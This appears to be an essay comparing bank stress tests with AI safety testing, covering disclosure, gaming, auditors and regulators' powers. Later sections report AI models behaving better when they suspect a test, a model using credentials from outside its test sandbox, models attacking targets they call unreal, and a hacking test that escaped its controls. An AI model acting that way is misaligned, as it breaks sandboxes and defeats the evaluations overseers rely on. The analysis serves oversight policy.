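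These comparisons don't add up to a single measure of safety. A CET1 ratio can combine a bank's losses on mortgages, credit cards and bonds because all of them are in dollars, but researchers have no agreed way to combine a model's skill at hacking with its tendency to deceive people or its usefulness to someone making a weapon. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by itself, which might serve as a unit for one kind of risk. Even this measure depends on the test conditions, since AISI has also found that measured ability rises when a model can use more computing power.

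Banks can check a projected loss rate against decades of defaults, but AI testing has no long record of losses. Nobody knows how many real attacks a 60 percent rate in a simulation implies. The number could be close to zero for ordinary users, who get Anthropic's models with the filters on. AISI wrote that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

The biggest difference is what follows a test. AI has no equivalent of the stress capital buffer, and governments have improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the American arrangements a licensing system in practice. Developers can't plan for such decisions the way banks can plan for a formula, and the public can't check whether similar models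 get similar treatment.

After the July incident, AISI paused its own highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Bank supervisors don't face the risk of a test escaping its controls, because the recessions in their stress tests are hypothetical.

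### What would make a tough test possible?

Judge, a Columbia University law professor, studied bank stress tests for a Microsoft project on lessons for AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge argued that American regulators were able to run a rigorous test in 2009 because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue any bank that failed and could not raise capital elsewhere. Without such means, regulators hesitate to produce bad news that might make a crisis worse.

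*Stress Testing During Times of War* (Judge, 2020) contrasts this with the European test of 2010, which covered 91 banks in 20 countries. The results were published, but investors did not believe them and markets barely reacted. Some of the banks that passed soon ran into trouble.

For AI, this suggests that a government should decide how it will handle a dangerous result before it starts testing. It might need the power to delay a release, or enough skilled staff to help a developer fix the fault. The parallel isn't exact, because a bad result can itself bring down a bank if depositors panic, while it does not make an AI model more dangerous. But it can embarrass a government that wants its AI industry to succeed, which also gives that government a reason to test less thoroughly.

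Judge also thinks supervisors can use a bank's own tests to learn something about how well it manages risk. A developer's self-assessment could serve the same purpose. Even if outsiders do not fully trust its conclusions, they can see which dangers the company considered and how it reasoned about them.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws lessons from Judge's study and seven others, on fields from aviation to nuclear energy. It calls for rigour about what a test measures, standard methods, and results that people can interpret. The July incident supports the call for rigour, since AISI's test of hacking ability also turned out to measure conduct. The lack of a common unit is a reason to want standard methods and interpretable results.

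Microsoft also listed bank stress testing among fields where tests may serve more to give insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. That description fits Britain and the EU better than the United States. Microsoft develops AI models and would be subject to any enforcement, so it has an interest in which version of the bank template governments adopt.

The tester's independence matters as well as its powers. In 1992 Congress created a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The small agency that ran it relied on a model fitted to old data, and both companies passed comfortably until shortly before the government had to rescue them in 2008. The Fed is better protected from political pressure because it has its own income and its governors serve long terms.

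CAISSI has little of that protection. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and more money would matter to a body with $10 million a year.

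### Auditors that the companies hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

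AI auditors could face pressure to be lenient, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each can choose whom to hire. Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure before 2008. The banks that put together mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. A few large banks supplied much of the business, so an agency that was too strict risked losing it to a competitor. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

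Company-paid audits can still be useful. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to common standards and can face penalties for bad work. The AI pledges would be more convincing with similar rules and with protection for auditors who report bad news. Auditors also need access. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the incidents in Anthropic's own tests gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. An auditor with much less access would have trouble finding anything the company had missed.

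The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as assessors in the government's classified tests, because the centers do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centers would take extra time and resources, although they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Developers could still decline to hand over their models under the current framework.

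## Should the firm being tested know the test in advance?

A supervisor can disclose its models and the scenario before a stress test, and the results afterwards. Knowing the models and the scenario in advance helps a bank plan for the test, or adapt to it without becoming safer. Disclosing the results mainly helps investors, depositors and the public.

### A published test that failed

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, published its whole stress test. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the part that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75 percent of the companies' business, to find out why the test missed the danger.

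To pass, each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and sharply higher or lower interest rates, plus 30 percent for management and operational risk. OFHEO assumed house prices would follow the path they took in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Prices on that path rose 2 percent over the first ten quarters, then fell 11 percent from peak to trough. In the actual crash, US prices fell almost 18 percent. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the early rise in prices probably kept projected losses low.

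OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, estimated its default model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it after the test took effect in 2002. At the end of 2007, the model implied that about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default over two years, while the actual rate was about 2 percent. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

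Frame and colleagues reran the test with better models and the house prices that followed. The table shows when projected losses first exceeded 0.45 percent of the loans, the legal minimum capital for this kind of business.

| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
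| Re-estimated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other additions | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO could not have known the actual house prices in advance, but it could have re-estimated the model with data it already had. Even then the warning would have come late, because the test covered only existing loans, and more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 or 2007.

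Disclosure may be one reason OFHEO left the model unchanged. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to run, so OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the government's official journal. A material change would have required another round of public comment and probably led to a fight with two companies that spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Congress also set OFHEO's budget every year, and the companies had allies there.

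Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* cites the case as evidence that gaming is the norm. Frame and colleagues think publication would have let the companies take risks the model missed, but they did not show that this happened. They have stronger evidence for another danger, that a published model becomes hard to change.

### Gaming and excessive caution

Keeping the test secret also has a drawback. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a theoretical model of a bank that understands its own risks better than the regulator does but wants to take more risk than is good for society.

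Suppose a bank is considering $1 billion of loans to hotels and will fail its test if the supervisor projects losses above $50 million. The supervisor's model is crude. It might project losses of 2 percent ($20 million), and the bank would pass, or 8 percent ($80 million), and it would fail.

| What the bank knows about the loans | The supervisor publishes a model that shows 2 percent | The supervisor keeps the model secret |
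|---|---|---|
| They are sound | The bank lends, and society benefits | The bank may not lend, for fear that the model shows 8 percent |
| They are dangerous | The bank lends and still passes | The bank may not lend, and society is safer |

In a 2020 summary for Duke University, Leitner and Williams explained when publishing the supervisor's model works better than keeping it secret. If the pass mark is fixed, publishing is better when banks' fear of failing outweighs their appetite for the risky asset. A supervisor that can lower the pass mark may do better to keep the model secret, since an easier test, like publishing, reassures cautious banks. But when banks differ greatly and must all meet the same mark, publishing is better, because a mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank may let a reckless one take too much risk.

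The supervisor can also disclose part of the model. It could tell banks only when the model rates an asset as very safe, so that they treat silence as a warning. Leitner and Williams found that this works best alongside a hard test, when failing does a bank little harm. When failing does a bank great harm, they favoured an easy test and no disclosure.

The American system only partly fits this theory, in which a bank either passes or fails. In the United States, a bad result usually raises a bank's capital requirement by some amount. The theory also doesn't measure how much gaming or lost lending occurs in practice, so it can't settle whether the Fed should publish its models.

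### Banks that copy the supervisor

Banks may move towards the supervisor's model even without seeing all of it. *Stress testing convergence* (Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane, 2016) compared the Fed's loan loss projections with those of 18 banks when the Fed described its models only in broad terms. The average gap between the two fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of loans between 2013 and 2015.

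Most of the change came from the Fed, whose projected loss rate fell from 7.5 to 6.0 percent, while the banks' fell from 5.3 to 4.6 percent. The gap shrank from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points on ordinary mortgages but grew from 3.6 to 4.6 on commercial property loans.

Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues thought better loans were the most likely reason for the lower loss rates, but they also took the convergence as a sign that banks were adapting their models to the Fed's. The figures are consistent with copying but don't prove it, because the banks' projections started lower and may have had less room to fall as loans improved.

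If banks do copy the Fed's model, they will also miss the risks it misses, which could leave the whole system short of capital. Copying would also weaken Schuermann's case for two sets of models, because agreement between them is reassuring only if they are independent. But the Risk.net comparison showed that the two sets still differed in 2026.

### The Fed opens its models to comment

In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Board proposed publishing full documentation of its stress test models every year and inviting public comment on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models (*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). Hintze (2026) traces the proposal to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results.

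The Fed argued that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require, and that this could help them lend more. Guynn argued for disclosure on grounds of legitimacy, warning in 2019 that secrecy could eventually undermine the Fed's independence. Guynn wanted full disclosure unless secrecy was needed to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a panic, or to encourage firms to share confidential information.

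Barr, the Fed governor who had praised the 2009 test, opposed the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted an "ossified exercise" with overly optimistic results, partly because banks would game it. He preferred that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements directly. According to the law firm Orrick's (2025) summary of one of his earlier speeches, he thought this would leave the Fed free to change its scenarios and models as needed.

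Schuermann accepts that full disclosure lets banks rearrange portfolios to reduce their capital requirements, but notes that any explicit capital formula has this problem. He also thinks that a test which feeds directly into a capital requirement needs more transparent models than one that only informs supervisors' judgement. Barr's alternative is therefore more coherent than simply defending secrecy, because it would remove the strongest reason to publish. But banks would then depend more on supervisors' discretion, which is also hard for outsiders to check.

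Publishing a scenario does much less harm after the Fed has measured banks' portfolios than before. If a bank knew that the scenario included a crash in office prices, it could sell its office loans before the measurement date and buy similar ones afterwards. This would improve its result without reducing its risk over most of the year. The proposal included a change to the measurement date.

The Board adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, largely as proposed. The Fed expects them to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Some of that reduction comes from averaging two years' results. The Fed will also run two market shocks on banks with large trading businesses and use the one that causes the larger loss, which makes it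 harder to prepare for a single shock.

Barr cast the only vote against. He had already objected in February, when the Board froze existing buffers until the public could comment on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze did not necessarily favour the banks. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the 2026 test produced the smallest fall in banks' combined capital since the 2020 reform, so new buffers might well have been lower. The better comparison with OFHEO will be how often the Fed changes its models once every material change needs public comment.

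### Training towards the test

AI developers can adapt the product itself to a test, either by training it on similar tasks or by choosing which version to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions are scored with normally distributed random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, so a developer that publishes only that score will make its model look better than it is.

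Safety tests can suffer from problems similar to those of Chatbot Arena, which measures what people like. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covertly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the researchers also found that models behaved better when they believed someone was testing them, so the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

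Secrecy helps with the first of these problems because it is harder for a developer to train a model on tasks the developer hasn't seen. A government can keep its exact tasks private and still publish the kinds of danger it tests for. It can also replace tasks that have become too familiar. Secrecy helps much less if the model can recognise from the artificial setting that it is being tested, even when the task is new.

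### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a mortgage in a Fed stress test, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026), the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of testing more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the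 model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Such suspicion could remove most of the evidence a test provides. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test but suspects it may be in a test in 96 of them. If those 96 runs reveal nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, only four are useful. A model that misbehaved half the time would have about a 6 percent chance of behaving well in all four (0.5⁴). With 100 useful runs, a model that misbehaved only 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record.

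This example is deliberately pessimistic. A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing that it is, and it might behave well either way. Suspicion also doesn't always improve behaviour, since GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 both attacked while describing their surroundings or their targets as unreal. Test awareness can so make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

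When a bank and its supervisor make different modelling errors, comparing their results can expose some of them. But if an AI model recognises both the developer's tests and the government's, their results can agree and both be wrong. A second tester still helps if its tests look more like ordinary use or if it can examine how the model behaves after release.

### Publishing the results

Publishing results is easier to justify, because the test is already over. The law requires the Fed to publish a summary of its stress test, and every June it publishes each bank's projected losses, revenue and capital ratios. Investors can compare banks and ask why a bank's own figures differ from the Fed's. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

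Some findings should remain secret, such as a working method for attacking a computer network. Publishing full transcripts could also help developers train towards the next test. But a government can usually keep the tasks secret and still disclose which model it tested, what kinds of danger it looked for, how often the model misbehaved and how often the model appeared to treat a task as a test.

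Without that much disclosure, customers can't compare models on a common test, outside researchers can't find mistakes in the government's methods, and voters can't judge whether officials ignored a bad result. Silence can also mislead people into assuming that a released model did well. If AISI had kept its July findings to itself, the public would have known about Mythos 5's attack only if Anthropic had chosen to disclose it.
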